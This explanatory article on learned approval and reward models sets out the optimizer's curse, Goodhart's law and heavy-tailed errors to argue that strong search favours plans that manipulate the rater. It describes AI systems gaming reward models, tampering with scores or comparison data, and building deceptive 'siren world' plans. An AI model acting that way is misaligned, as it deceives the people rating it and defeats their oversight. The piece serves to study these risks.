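# Manipulative plans as adversarial examples against learned models of human approval

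## What is a learned model of human approval, and what does searching against it mean?

An approval model is a function, learned from data, that predicts how highly a person would rate a plan or an answer. Engineers build such models because people often want things from a machine that are easy to recognise but hard to write down. Most people can pick the better of two summaries or holiday plans, for example, even though nobody has a formula for a good one. Once a model can predict those choices, a computer can use it to score thousands or millions of candidates that no person will ever see, and keep the highest-scoring ones.

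That last step worries AI safety researchers because a learned model makes mistakes, and a process that selects plans for high scores will also select for the mistakes that raise them. A further argument is that plans that deceive, pressure or change the person form a natural group among those the model rates too highly. Judging that argument requires some background, starting with how the scores are produced.

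### From comparisons to scores

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to teach simulated robots and game-playing programs tasks that had no scoring rule, such as a backflip. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer, and the experiments with real people needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. The researchers then trained a neural network to assign a number to each moment of behaviour, so that the clips people preferred had higher totals.

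The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Each item *i* gets a score *r_i*, and the probability that a judge prefers *i* to *j* is

P(*i* over *j*) = exp(*r_i*) / (exp(*r_i*) + exp(*r_j*)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r_i* − *r_j*))).

Suppose the model gives one summary a score of 2.0 and another a score of 1.0. The difference is 1, so the formula predicts that a person will pick the first summary with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Training compares such predictions with what people chose. The penalty for a single comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. Here it is 0.31 if the person picked the first summary and 1.31 if they picked the second. Training adjusts the network to lower the average penalty.

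Christiano and colleagues compare this scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. To allow for careless answers, they also assume that a person responds at random 10% of the time, so their model never predicts a choice with more than 95% confidence, however large the gap in scores.

The model's prediction of which option a person will prefer depends only on the difference between the options' scores. As Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 8.3 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that such a model should be checked by how well it predicts comparisons outside its training data and how systems behave after training on it, rather than by reading its raw score as an amount of value.

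A reward model is an approval model trained on human comparisons and used to score a language model's answers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) gathered 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts to build an early large one. They took a language model that could already write summaries and added an output layer that returns one number. Their hired labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, put the usual rate of agreement between annotators at 60 to 75%. Some of the disagreement presumably comes from taste and some from carelessness, but both add noise to the judgments the reward model is trained to predict.

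Reward models are now a standard part of making chatbots. Lambert divides the training that follows a language model's initial training into imitation of good examples, training on preferences, and training on tasks with checkable answers. Reward models are used mainly in the training on preferences, which deals with style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. The preference labels can come from the public, expert raters, other AI systems or automatic checkers. When another AI system makes the comparisons, the reward model's score is one step further removed from human approval.

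### Planning, sampling and reinforcement learning

Search here means any process that generates candidates and favours those with high scores. The simplest example is an explicit planner, which takes a set of possible plans, predicts the consequences of each, passes a description of them to the approval model, and carries out the plan *p* that maximises the model's score, *s(p)*. The size of the set matters a great deal, because a plan made up of thirty yes-or-no decisions has more than a billion variants, and the planner may choose one that a sensible person would not have thought of.

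Best-of-*n* sampling leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes *n* answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. According to Lambert, related techniques often run in the expensive "Pro" versions of chat products, which use extra computing power on each query. In a variant called rejection sampling, developers use the highest-scoring answers as new training examples, typically after generating 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt.

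Reinforcement learning changes the system that produces the answers, which researchers call a policy. For a language model, the policy assigns a probability to each possible answer to a given prompt. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. This cycle repeats for thousands of small steps. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) states the premise that if the learned reward is a good stand-in for the true one, raising the average learned reward should also raise the average true reward.

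Methods differ in when they search against the approval model. A planner or a best-of-*n* sampler uses the model every time it makes a choice. In reinforcement learning, the search happens during training, when the reward model's scores shape the policy, and the trained policy then answers without using the reward model.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Before any optimisation for the score, a system already produces some answers often and others almost never. That starting point is its base distribution. Researchers measure the distance from it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a new policy π and a base distribution π₀ it is

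KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over answers *y* drawn from π, of log(π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)).

If the new policy and the base distribution are identical, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is zero. If the new policy always gives the same answer, and the base distribution gives that answer once in a thousand tries, the divergence is log 1000, or about 6.9 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms).

Best-of-*n* sampling has a convenient formula. Give every answer a rank *u* between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the base distribution that scores no higher. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on that scale, while the highest of *n* draws has density *n·uⁿ⁻¹*, crowded towards the top. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winning draws gives

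KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

For *n* = 1,000 this comes to 6.91 − 0.999, or about 5.9 nats. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) sampled up to 60,000 answers per prompt, which reached about 10 nats. Sixty times as many samples added only about four nats, because the distance grows with the logarithm of *n*.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound, although many papers treat it as exact. Their counterexample has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. However many draws the sampler takes, at most it gives the better answer every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as *n* increases. The formula is close when each single answer is so improbable that the *n* draws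 hardly ever contain a repeat, as is usual with long pieces of text.

In reinforcement learning, KL divergence is also used to limit how far the policy moves from its starting point. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty of β log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) from each score, where β is a constant. If β is 0.1, an answer that has become twenty times as probable as it was at the start loses about 0.3 points. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a handful of outputs and keeps those outputs similar to the text the reward model was trained on.

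KL divergence is an imperfect measure of optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for a comparable amount of optimisation, and they advise against using it to compare the two methods. A policy can drift a long way in ways that don't affect the score, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence. An explicit planner that takes the maximum over all plans may have no base distribution to measure from.

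### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input, found by search, that makes a learned model give a badly wrong output. In the standard example, from 2014, Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues at Google took a photograph of a panda, which a neural network labelled "panda" with 58% confidence. They worked out which direction of change in each pixel would most increase the network's error, and moved every pixel in that direction by an amount too small for the eye to notice. The network then labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99% confidence. Random noise of the same strength rarely causes such an error, because it isn't chosen to exploit the network's weak points.

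For an approval model, the counterpart of an adversarial image is a bad plan with an excellent score. Goodfellow's team used the network's inner workings to find their image, but best-of-*n* sampling uses only the scores and can also find an input on which the model is wrong.

### Two ways for a score to be too high

A plan is overrated when its predicted approval is higher than its real value to the person. Take "real value" to mean the rating that the person would endorse if they were well informed and nobody had manipulated them. Philosophers dispute that definition, but it is enough to work with. Three quantities then matter: the model's score *s*, the rating *h* that the person would in fact give, and the endorsed rating *v*. The total error splits into

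*s* − *v* = (*s* − *h*) + (*h* − *v*).

The first bracket is the modelling error and the second is the judgement error. (The subtraction assumes that all three sit on a common scale, which somebody has to fix by convention, since comparisons determine only differences. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.)

An estate agent who tries to guess what a client will like can make either mistake. Suppose every house the client has praised had a large garden and was on a quiet street. The agent attributes the praise to the gardens and shows him the house with the largest garden in town, which is next to a motorway. The client dislikes it as soon as he steps out of the car. This is modelling error, because the fault is in the agent's beliefs about what the client likes, not in the client's judgement.

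Now suppose that the agent shows him a house where fresh paint hides the damp. She predicts that he will give it a nine out of ten, and he does. He would have given it a three if he had read a surveyor's report. Her modelling error is zero and his judgement error is six points. The two errors can also partly cancel. If she had underestimated how much he likes fresh paint, her prediction would have been closer to the real worth of the house, but only by accident.

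Both kinds of error appear in the summarisation work. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers make small edits that improved existing summaries, then checked whether the reward model scored the improved versions higher. When an edit made the summary shorter, human evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the largest reward model tested this way scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The model's scores favoured long summaries more than people did, which is modelling error. In an earlier project on the same method, labellers gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. Calling that judgement error assumes the researchers' opinion was better informed, which seems reasonable for summaries but would be harder to defend for politics or poetry.

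The split matters because a remedy for one part can leave the other unchanged. More comparisons and larger reward models bring *s* closer to *h*. Stiennon and colleagues found that each doubling of the training data raised their reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%, and each doubling of its size by about 1.8%. Neither reduces *h* − *v*. A perfect model of the client in the damp house would still predict a nine, and if the training comparisons come from people who never saw the surveyor's report, the model learns their mistake. Changing what the reward tracks may reduce *h* − *v*. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training on an oracle reward, which stood in for a perfect one, raised evaluators' approval of wrong answers much less than training on an ordinary, imperfect reward.

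### Fooling the model and tampering with it

An AI system can get a higher score from an approval model than its plan deserves in two ways. It can choose a plan whose description the model scores too highly, or it can tamper with the scoring system, for instance by overwriting the score in memory or altering the file of human comparisons before the next round of training. A student who wants a better mark than her essay deserves has similar options. She can write to suit the examiner's known weaknesses, using long words and praising his book, or she can break into the office at night and change the mark in the register.

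The second option is tampering, which requires access to the evaluator as a physical object. The first option requires no such access, because the approval model runs exactly as designed and gives a wrong answer for a particular input. Plans that manipulate a person can make this distinction less clear, since carrying one out changes someone in the world. But the system chose the plan beforehand, because an intact model scored its description highly. A planner with no access to its own hardware, and with the approval model inside it as a fixed mathematical function, could still choose such a plan, and the argument about manipulative plans requires only that possibility.

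## Why does stronger search find plans that the model overrates?

An approval model overrates some plans and underrates others, and over a large collection of ordinary plans these errors may cancel out. They don't cancel for the plan that wins a search, because it may have won through a large error in its favour. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Someone who follows that recommendation should expect the option to be worth less than its estimate, even when none of the individual estimates is biased upward.

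### Why the winner disappoints

Take a fixed set of plans and suppose that the scores are unbiased, meaning that the error on each plan averages zero over many repetitions of the scoring. Call the truly best plan *b* and the plan with the highest score *w*. The winner can change from one repetition to the next, while *b* stays the same. Since *w* has the highest score, its score is never below that of *b*. The average score of *b* equals its true value, because the scores are unbiased. And no plan is worth more than *b*. Writing E for an average over repetitions, these three facts give

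E[*s*(*w*)] ≥ E[*s*(*b*)] = *v*(*b*) ≥ E[*v*(*w*)].

So the winner's score is on average at least as high as its true value, and strictly higher if errors sometimes put a worse plan in first place. The argument doesn't assume that the errors follow a particular distribution or that they are independent of one another.

The reference entry *Optimizer’s curse* quotes an example from Smith and Winkler in which three options are all worth zero. If each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With thirty options, that average is about 2, according to *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The average rises with the number of candidates because each one is another chance for an unusually large error.

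Disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, because a plan that is far better than the rest will usually be chosen for its true value rather than for an error in its estimate. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper replaces some wrong simulation results but keeps this finding.

### Ordinary noise does not cause disaster

Suppose now that plans vary in quality. Each plan's true value *v* and error *e* are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the plan's score is *s* = *v* + *e*. If we know only that a plan scored 4, our best guess is that 2 points come from value and 2 from error, since the two have identical distributions. The same even split holds for any score, so the winner's expected true value is half its score.

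The average results for searches of different sizes are:

| Plans compared | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Best true value available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

When the search grows from 100 plans to 10,000, the overstatement rises from about 1.8 points to 2.7, but the chosen plan's true value also rises from about 1.8 to 2.7. Noisier scores slow this improvement but don't reverse it. If the errors had a standard deviation of 3, the highest-scoring of 10,000 plans would score about 12 and have a true value of only about 1.2, which is still better than a plan picked at random.

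The statistician Andrew Gelman makes the same distinction in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post that shares its title with the original paper. He locates the curse in the estimate of how well things will go, and says the choice itself need not be bad. The overestimate can still do harm if someone compares the winner with an option whose value they already know. Suppose a safe plan is worth exactly 2. The winner of 100 uncertain plans has an estimated value of 3.5 but is worth 1.8 on average.

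The optimizer's curse alone therefore doesn't explain why strong search should end in disaster. That requires errors of a less convenient kind.

### When large errors are not rare enough

A distribution has a light tail if very large values become rare at least as fast as an exponential curve falls, and a heavy tail if they become rare more slowly than any exponential curve falls. Normal distributions have light tails. Wealth and city sizes are common examples of quantities with heavy-tailed distributions.

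The result is different if the true values stay as before but the chance of an error larger than *x* is 1/*x*³ for any *x* above 1. An error larger than 10 then affects one plan in a thousand, and an error larger than 100 affects one in a million. (These errors average 1.5, but subtracting 1.5 from every score wouldn't change the ranking.) The winner of 100 plans typically scores about 6 and is worth about 0.9 on average. The winner of 10,000 typically scores about 24 and is worth less than 0.2. With a million plans, the winning score is usually above 100, and the winner's average true value is about 0.04, hardly better than that of a plan picked at random. The best plan of the million is worth nearly 5, but that is small compared with an error of 100.

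Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both results. They model search as accepting only plans whose score exceeds a threshold, then raise the threshold without limit. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the accepted plans falls back to that of an unselected plan. If the error has a light enough tail and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted plans grows without limit. (They also prove a related theorem about KL penalties.)

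A high correlation between score and true value gives little protection when the score's errors are heavy-tailed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with errors that follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. In one case, the errors are so small overall that the correlation is about 0.99999. Selecting more strictly for the score raises the true value at first, then lowers it sharply, until it returns to the average of an unselected plan. As a rule of thumb, the results suggest accepting no fewer than the top 49% of candidates when the correlation is 0.9, and no fewer than the top 14% when it is 0.99. Accepting only the top 1% calls for a correlation of 0.99995. These limits depend on the distributions studied, and with normal errors a far stricter selection would be safe.

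Kwa and colleagues looked for signs of heavy-tailed errors in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 chatbot answers roughly followed a normal curve. When each model scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked normal, while the larger model's were ambiguous. A separate search for high-scoring token strings found nothing extreme. They conclude that the errors are probably light-tailed, because heavy-tailed errors would usually make the scores heavy-tailed too.

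That is some reassurance about moderate search on models like these. But 16,000 samples contain little information about one-in-a-billion events. Kwa and colleagues' positive result also requires errors to be independent of true value, and they doubt that this holds in practice.

### When the worst plans have the largest errors

Independence means that the model is no more likely to overrate a terrible plan than an excellent one. This is implausible for plans that hide their defects.

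Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption and allow true value and error to be correlated. They find that stronger selection still keeps improving the result if both are normal and true value varies more than error. When error varies more, stronger selection can make the result worse. For example, if the errors had four times the variance of the true values and a correlation of −0.75 with them, the same formulas imply that expected true value would fall by a quarter point for each extra point of score. This failure would be easy to detect, because higher-scoring plans would tend to be worse even among ordinary plans.

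Their second example has a heavy-tailed error that tends to be larger when the true value is smaller. True values are never negative and average 1. In one version, selecting plans that score above 100 yields an average true value of about 0.0001, which is almost the lowest possible. With independent errors, the true value would only have returned to the average.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome can be even worse when true value has no lower limit. In their construction, the errors have the same mean and variance for good and bad plans, but a slightly heavier tail for bad ones. As selection becomes stricter, the expected true value falls without limit. Checking the mean and variance of the errors at every level of quality would not reveal the problem.

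El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommendation algorithm whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever he has been shown. The measure they use to choose the algorithm's settings assumes that his tastes shift much less easily than they really do. Across 100,000 settings, the measure has a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. Yet the setting that maximises the measure gives him a satisfaction of 986, while the best setting gives 56,539. They caution that such a simple example is not compelling evidence about real systems. It does show that a measure can correlate strongly with satisfaction even when the setting that maximises it is very poor.

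### Low error in training, large losses in use

Engineers usually test an approval model by its average error on plans like those in its training data. This average gives little weight to rare plans, but a search may select exactly those plans.

Suppose that a model scores every plan correctly except one. That plan has a true value of −10, but the model gives it +10, and it makes up one in 100,000 of the plans in the training distribution. The best plan is worth 5 and scores 5. The model's average error is only 20/100,000, or 0.0002, and a test on 10,000 randomly chosen plans would miss the bad one about 90% of the time. But a planner that searches all plans and chooses the highest-scoring one will always choose the bad plan. Its regret, the difference in true value between the best plan and the chosen one, is 15.

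Some guarantee is still possible. Let ε be the average size of the error on the training distribution, and suppose that every plan has at least probability *p* there. The chosen plan can only beat the best one if the model overrates the former, underrates the latter, or does both, by enough to close the gap between them. The regret is therefore no larger than those two errors added together. Each of the two plans contributes at least *p* times its error to the average, so

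regret ≤ ε/*p*.

In the example, the bound is 0.0002 × 100,000 = 20, and the actual regret is 15. For a given training distribution that covers every plan, a small enough error guarantees low regret. But for any error threshold fixed in advance, however small, a distribution in which a bad plan is rare enough can still allow a large regret. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al.) proves a result of this kind for reinforcement learning.

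The bound becomes useless for long plans. A plan of 100 steps with ten options at each step has 10¹⁰⁰ variants. Even if the training data gave every variant equal weight, *p* would be 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and keeping the regret below 1 would require an average error below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Nobody could measure an error that small, let alone achieve it, and Stiennon and colleagues had fewer than 65,000 comparisons to train on.

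A model that has learned what makes plans good may judge most new combinations correctly without having seen every plan, just as a person who has never been offered a holiday in a submarine can still say sensible things about one. This is why learned models are useful. But to protect against a maximising planner, the model must judge *every* combination well enough that no bad plan outranks the good ones. A network can classify most images correctly and still fail on some, as the one that labelled a panda a gibbon did.

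Longer plans also have more time to change the conditions under which the patterns the model learned held true. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the example of instruments that measure wind speed, whose readings predict wind damage well until the wind exceeds what the instruments can withstand. Beyond that point, the readings may be systematically too low, and collecting more data on calm days wouldn't reveal the problem.

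### When the search learns where the errors are

Best-of-*n* sampling draws each answer without using the scores of earlier ones. If one answer in a million contains a phrase that earns a huge undeserved bonus, a best-of-1,000 sampler will draw such an answer on about one prompt in a thousand.

Reinforcement learning can exploit the same discovery much further. Once the policy has produced the phrase and received the bonus, training makes the phrase more likely, which produces more examples to reward. If its frequency doubled each round, twenty rounds would take it from one in a million answers to nearly all of them. But training can't reward an answer that never appears, so it may take a long time to find very rare errors.

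A planner that can predict how the approval model will respond can work out which features raise the score and build a plan around them, instead of finding an overrated plan by chance. Goodfellow's team calculated which pixels to change in much the same way. An evaluation-seeking agent, whose only aim is a high score, would have strong reason to plan like this. How often an error occurs in the base distribution then matters much less than whether the planner can construct an example of it.

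### Four varieties of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people use it for control. Researchers now use "Goodhart's law" for many cases in which pursuing a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal, stops serving the goal. Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, and he and David Manheim later defined them more formally. The basketball examples below are Garrabrant's.

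| Kind | What goes wrong | In basketball | With an approval model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for the proxy also selects for noise | A random seven-foot man probably plays worse than a shorter star | The winning plan has a lucky error |
| Extremal | Extreme values occur where the usual relationship fails | The tallest man on record needed leg braces to walk | The winning plan is unlike the training data |
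| Causal | Raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal | Someone takes up basketball in order to grow taller | The system writes longer answers because good answers used to be long |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the proxy | Players lie about their height | A system with aims of its own designs plans to suit the model |

The optimizer's curse is a case of regressional Goodhart. Garrabrant calls this kind by far the most benign and advises still choosing the option with the highest proxy value when it is the only problem. That advice is sound when the noise is normally distributed, but it can fail when the noise is independent and heavy-tailed, which *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* also classes as regressional. In the heavy-tailed example above, a plan that scores 5 has a higher expected value than one that scores 100.

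Manheim and Garrabrant call errors far from the training data extremal, and divide them into cases where the model learned too simple a rule and cases where the rule itself changes. Garrabrant shows that a limit on what is possible can also make a proxy fail at extreme values. For example, suppose a cloud of points is plotted with true value on one axis and the proxy on the other. The two are positively correlated within the cloud, but no point can lie outside a large circle around its centre. A moderate search for a high proxy value also finds points with high true value, but a search through enough points ends at the edge of the circle where the proxy is highest, and the true value there is only average.

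Causal errors arise because an approval model learns from correlations in its data. In an example from Gao and colleagues, if informative answers tend to be long, a reward model learns to favour length. Selecting answers by its score then yields longer answers that are no better. The estate agent made a similar mistake when she took her client's love of quiet streets for a love of gardens.

Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the adversarial category for cases with a second agent that has different goals. A best-of-*n* sampler has no goals, so the adversarial examples it finds are regressional, extremal or causal failures rather than adversarial ones. Gao and colleagues use the label for policies that actively manipulate the proxy. They didn't expect the models in their 2022 experiments to be capable of this, and warned that their measurements might not extend to systems that are.

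### Can a careful Bayesian escape?

Smith and Winkler proposed a remedy they call "disciplined skepticism". Before looking at the scores, the decision maker writes down a prior, which is a probability distribution over how good the plans are, and a description of how accurate the scores are. The decision maker then uses Bayes' rule to combine these with each score and chooses the plan with the highest corrected value.

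In the normal example, the correction halves every score. The winning plan out of 10,000 gets an estimate of 2.7 instead of 5.4, which is right on average, so the disappointment disappears. The same plan wins, because halving all the scores leaves their order unchanged.

Allowing for noise can change the ranking of options if some scores are more reliable than others. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of its contents. One label reads 50 and is exact. The other nine estimates are very noisy, and the highest is 60. Picking the highest estimate yields only 45 coins, because all nine noisy boxes hold that number. Someone who allowed for the noise would have taken the box marked 50.

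This remedy can also deal with heavy tails. A Bayesian who knew the error distribution in the earlier example would treat a score of 100 as a sign of error and prefer a plan that scored around 4. *AISC team report soft optimization Bayes and Goodhart* describes the ideal case, in which an agent whose beliefs captured all the available information about its goals would anticipate the overestimates and avoid Goodhart's law as far as its knowledge allowed. This is a serious objection to the claim that strong search must go wrong, because it attributes the failure to using raw scores without correcting them for likely error.

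The usual reply is that the discount can only be as good as the beliefs behind it. Suppose the Bayesian wrongly believes that the errors are normally distributed, with the same spread as the true values. He halves the score of 100 to 50 and still picks that plan, which is worth almost nothing. He has corrected for the wrong kind of error, and the search is now maximising another imperfect score.

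*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Garrabrant, suggests that regressional Goodhart seems the easiest kind to beat because one can "just use Bayes". Demski's *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* withdraws that claim. Strong guarantees for Bayesian methods often depend on realizability, the assumption that at least one of the hypotheses under consideration is exactly true. This assumption will usually fail because the world is far more complicated than any set of hypotheses that fits inside a computer. He thinks that calibration, which means correcting estimates until they are right on average at each level, does more to address regressional errors. But calibration relies on experience, and extreme scores are by definition rare in a system's experience.

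Demski also doubts that spreading probability over several accounts of what people value would make strong search safe. Suppose a system gives 30% probability to the correct account and 35% to each of two wrong ones. Plan A is worth 3 on all three accounts. Plan B is worth 10 on both wrong accounts and −10 on the correct one. Plan B's expected value is 7 − 3 = 4, which is higher than Plan A's 3, so the system picks Plan B even though it gave the correct account substantial weight.

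A commenter on Demski's essay replied that such sacrifices may be rarer than the arithmetic suggests. If each plausible account includes steep losses for neglecting anything important, a plan that scores terribly on one will probably score badly on the others too. Demski accepts that accounts learned from the same data should largely agree, but he doesn't think this is quite enough. Accounts that agree on the data can still disagree about plans unlike any in it, and a strong search can reach those plans.

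## Why would plans that change the person be among the overrated ones?

A strong search finds overrated plans because it selects for high scores, but those plans might have nothing else in common. One might score high because of a lucky error, another because it is very long. According to the argument about manipulative plans, some of them will gain approval by deceiving, pressuring or changing the person rather than by serving them. There are reasons to expect such plans to score high on almost any task.

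The argument has three premises:

1. Nobody was manipulating most of the people whose ratings trained the approval model, so the model has little data on people under manipulation.
2. Influencing the person who approves is a cheap way to raise approval, whatever the task.
3. Where manipulation works, the person's own rating is too high, so collecting more ratings teaches the model the same mistake.

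If all three hold, a strong enough search will find manipulative plans, they will score higher than honest plans, and further training on ratings won't correct those scores.

### One bad plan in 10,000

Suppose one plan in 10,000 is manipulative, scores 8 and is worth −10. The other plans follow the earlier example with normal noise. Fewer than one in 100 million ordinary plans scores above 8, so a manipulative plan gets the top score in almost every search that includes one. The chance that a search over *n* plans includes at least one manipulative plan is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

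| Plans compared | Chance of meeting a manipulative plan | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | −5.3 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | −10.0 |

The winning plan's average true value peaks at about 200 plans and drops below zero at about 2,200. Its average score rises throughout the table, so an engineer who watched only the score would see steady improvement. Testing on random plans would not reveal the problem either, because manipulative plans add less than 0.002 to an average error of about 0.8.

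The result depends heavily on manipulative plans scoring 8. If they scored only 3, one that turned up among 100 plans would win about 18% of the time. It would almost never win among 10,000 plans, because the best ordinary plan would score about 5.4. Stronger search would then make the outcome safer. The argument therefore requires manipulative plans to outscore the best honest plans that the same search can find, not just to score higher than they deserve.

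### Persuading the rater and altering the person

A plan can manipulate the rater through its wording. For example, a proposal for a new hospital might flatter the reader, hide the cost in an appendix and play on a fear of delay. The manipulation succeeds once the reader approves the proposal, before construction begins. Other plans manipulate the rater through their effects. A news service might slowly convince a subscriber that every other source lies, after which he rates the service very highly.

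For plans of the second kind, the timing of the rating matters. If the approval model predicts what the person would say on reading a description beforehand, later changes to the person can't affect the rating. An honest description of the news service would put most people off, so the plan would score well only if the description hid what was going to happen or the reader misjudged it. If the model predicts what the person will say afterwards, the plan will already have changed the person giving the rating.

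In 2022, the AI safety researchers Alex Turner and Garrett Baker gave an extreme example of a harmful description. In it, a group of people with enhanced abilities spends 5,000 years working out how many diamonds a plan would produce, then writes down the answer as the plan's value. Although this group is far more careful than any real evaluator, Turner and Baker expect that some long sequence of commands would impair everyone in it, so that they stopped early and wrote down an enormous number. They expect this because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, and human minds aren't secure against every input.

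This claim is only that such a sequence exists among the possible plans. Nobody has produced one, and a planner that can't find one gains nothing. A planner that took the maximum over all plans would find one by definition, but no physical computer can check 10¹⁰⁰ plans one at a time. The example shows that careful evaluation offers no guarantee against unlimited search, but it doesn't show how much search would be needed to defeat a careful person.

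### What the approval model has seen

The raters who trained the early reward models judged short clips and summaries, and none had spent months under the influence of a persistent adviser. An approval model trained on such ratings has to extrapolate when a plan would put someone in that position.

A lack of data on manipulative plans makes the model likely to misjudge them badly, but it could just as easily underrate them as overrate them. The search favours overrated plans because it selects for high scores. Lack of data is an equally good reason to expect errors on any other unfamiliar plan, such as one for a colony on the sea floor, so we need the other premises to explain why manipulative plans in particular would be overrated.

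Approval models do get some training data on manipulation. People who rate chatbot answers sometimes read flattery and overconfident claims, so their ratings reflect some mild manipulation. Many reward models also start out as language models, whose training text includes a great deal about fraud, advertising and propaganda. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) notes that even novels contain examples of manipulation. The paper warns that a language model may learn to imitate them, but an approval model could also learn from the same text how people respond to manipulation.

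Knowledge of how manipulation works can raise a model's score for a manipulative plan as well as lower it. Victims of an investment fraud are often delighted with their returns until the money disappears. A model that has learned how fraud works will correctly predict that they would rate the scheme highly before then. It will predict a low rating only if its training taught it to predict how they would rate the scheme once they knew about the fraud.

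### Why influence would be cheap

How to honestly improve a plan usually depends on the task. Designing a better bridge requires knowledge of steel, and designing a better diet requires knowledge of nutrition. But if the same person rates both plans and tends to trust confident language, confident language raises both scores. One discovery about the rater therefore raises scores on every task she rates. This is the main reason to expect manipulative plans to form a group among the overrated ones instead of appearing as isolated accidents.

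Carroll and colleagues tie the danger to how easily a system can influence people. They say a system has an incentive to do something if doing it would increase the reward in training. Systems that can easily influence people often have an incentive to change them, because the systems' rewards usually depend on what people do, while systems that can barely affect people have little incentive to try. More time also gives a system more opportunities. A recommendation algorithm that optimises over months of viewing might make somebody addicted, which no algorithm could do with a single video.

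Easy influence would still do little harm if it were easier to make something good than to make it look good. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, compared the two in 2014 with a thought experiment about an evil superintelligent AI. Its captors have confined it so that it can only propose future worlds. People inspect each proposal, and the AI faithfully carries out any they approve. Armstrong argues that it would design a "siren world", which looks irresistible on inspection and conceals terrible suffering. The inspectors can use their values, summary statistics and cleverest questions, but all of these together are far simpler than an entire future universe, so the AI has plenty of room to hide things.

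Armstrong then removes the AI from the scenario. The siren world is still a possible world, so anyone who searched every possible world for the one that inspectors like best could come across it, even if no one meant to deceive the inspectors.

One reply is that genuinely good worlds may be far more common than siren worlds, because a siren world needs both the misery and the machinery to hide it. Armstrong answers with the "marketing world", which contains no deliberately hidden evil but in which every feature exists to impress the inspector. A good world would rarely score higher, because happy people don't spend their days proving to hypothetical observers that they are happy. He compares a population of independent, happy people with one of centrally controlled puppets. Whatever scale the observer uses, the puppeteer can make the puppets act out a higher score.

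This makes it plausible that the most impressive world won't be the best one, but it doesn't show that the most impressive world will be bad. If appearance and quality were unrelated among the worlds that pass a basic inspection, the most impressive of them would be of average quality. The result is bad only if appearance comes at the expense of quality, as when a city spends its repair budget on façades and lets the drains decay. The toy case assumes a severe conflict of this kind by giving manipulative plans a true value of −10. If they were worth 0 instead, strong search would miss better plans, but the person would end up no worse off than with an average plan.

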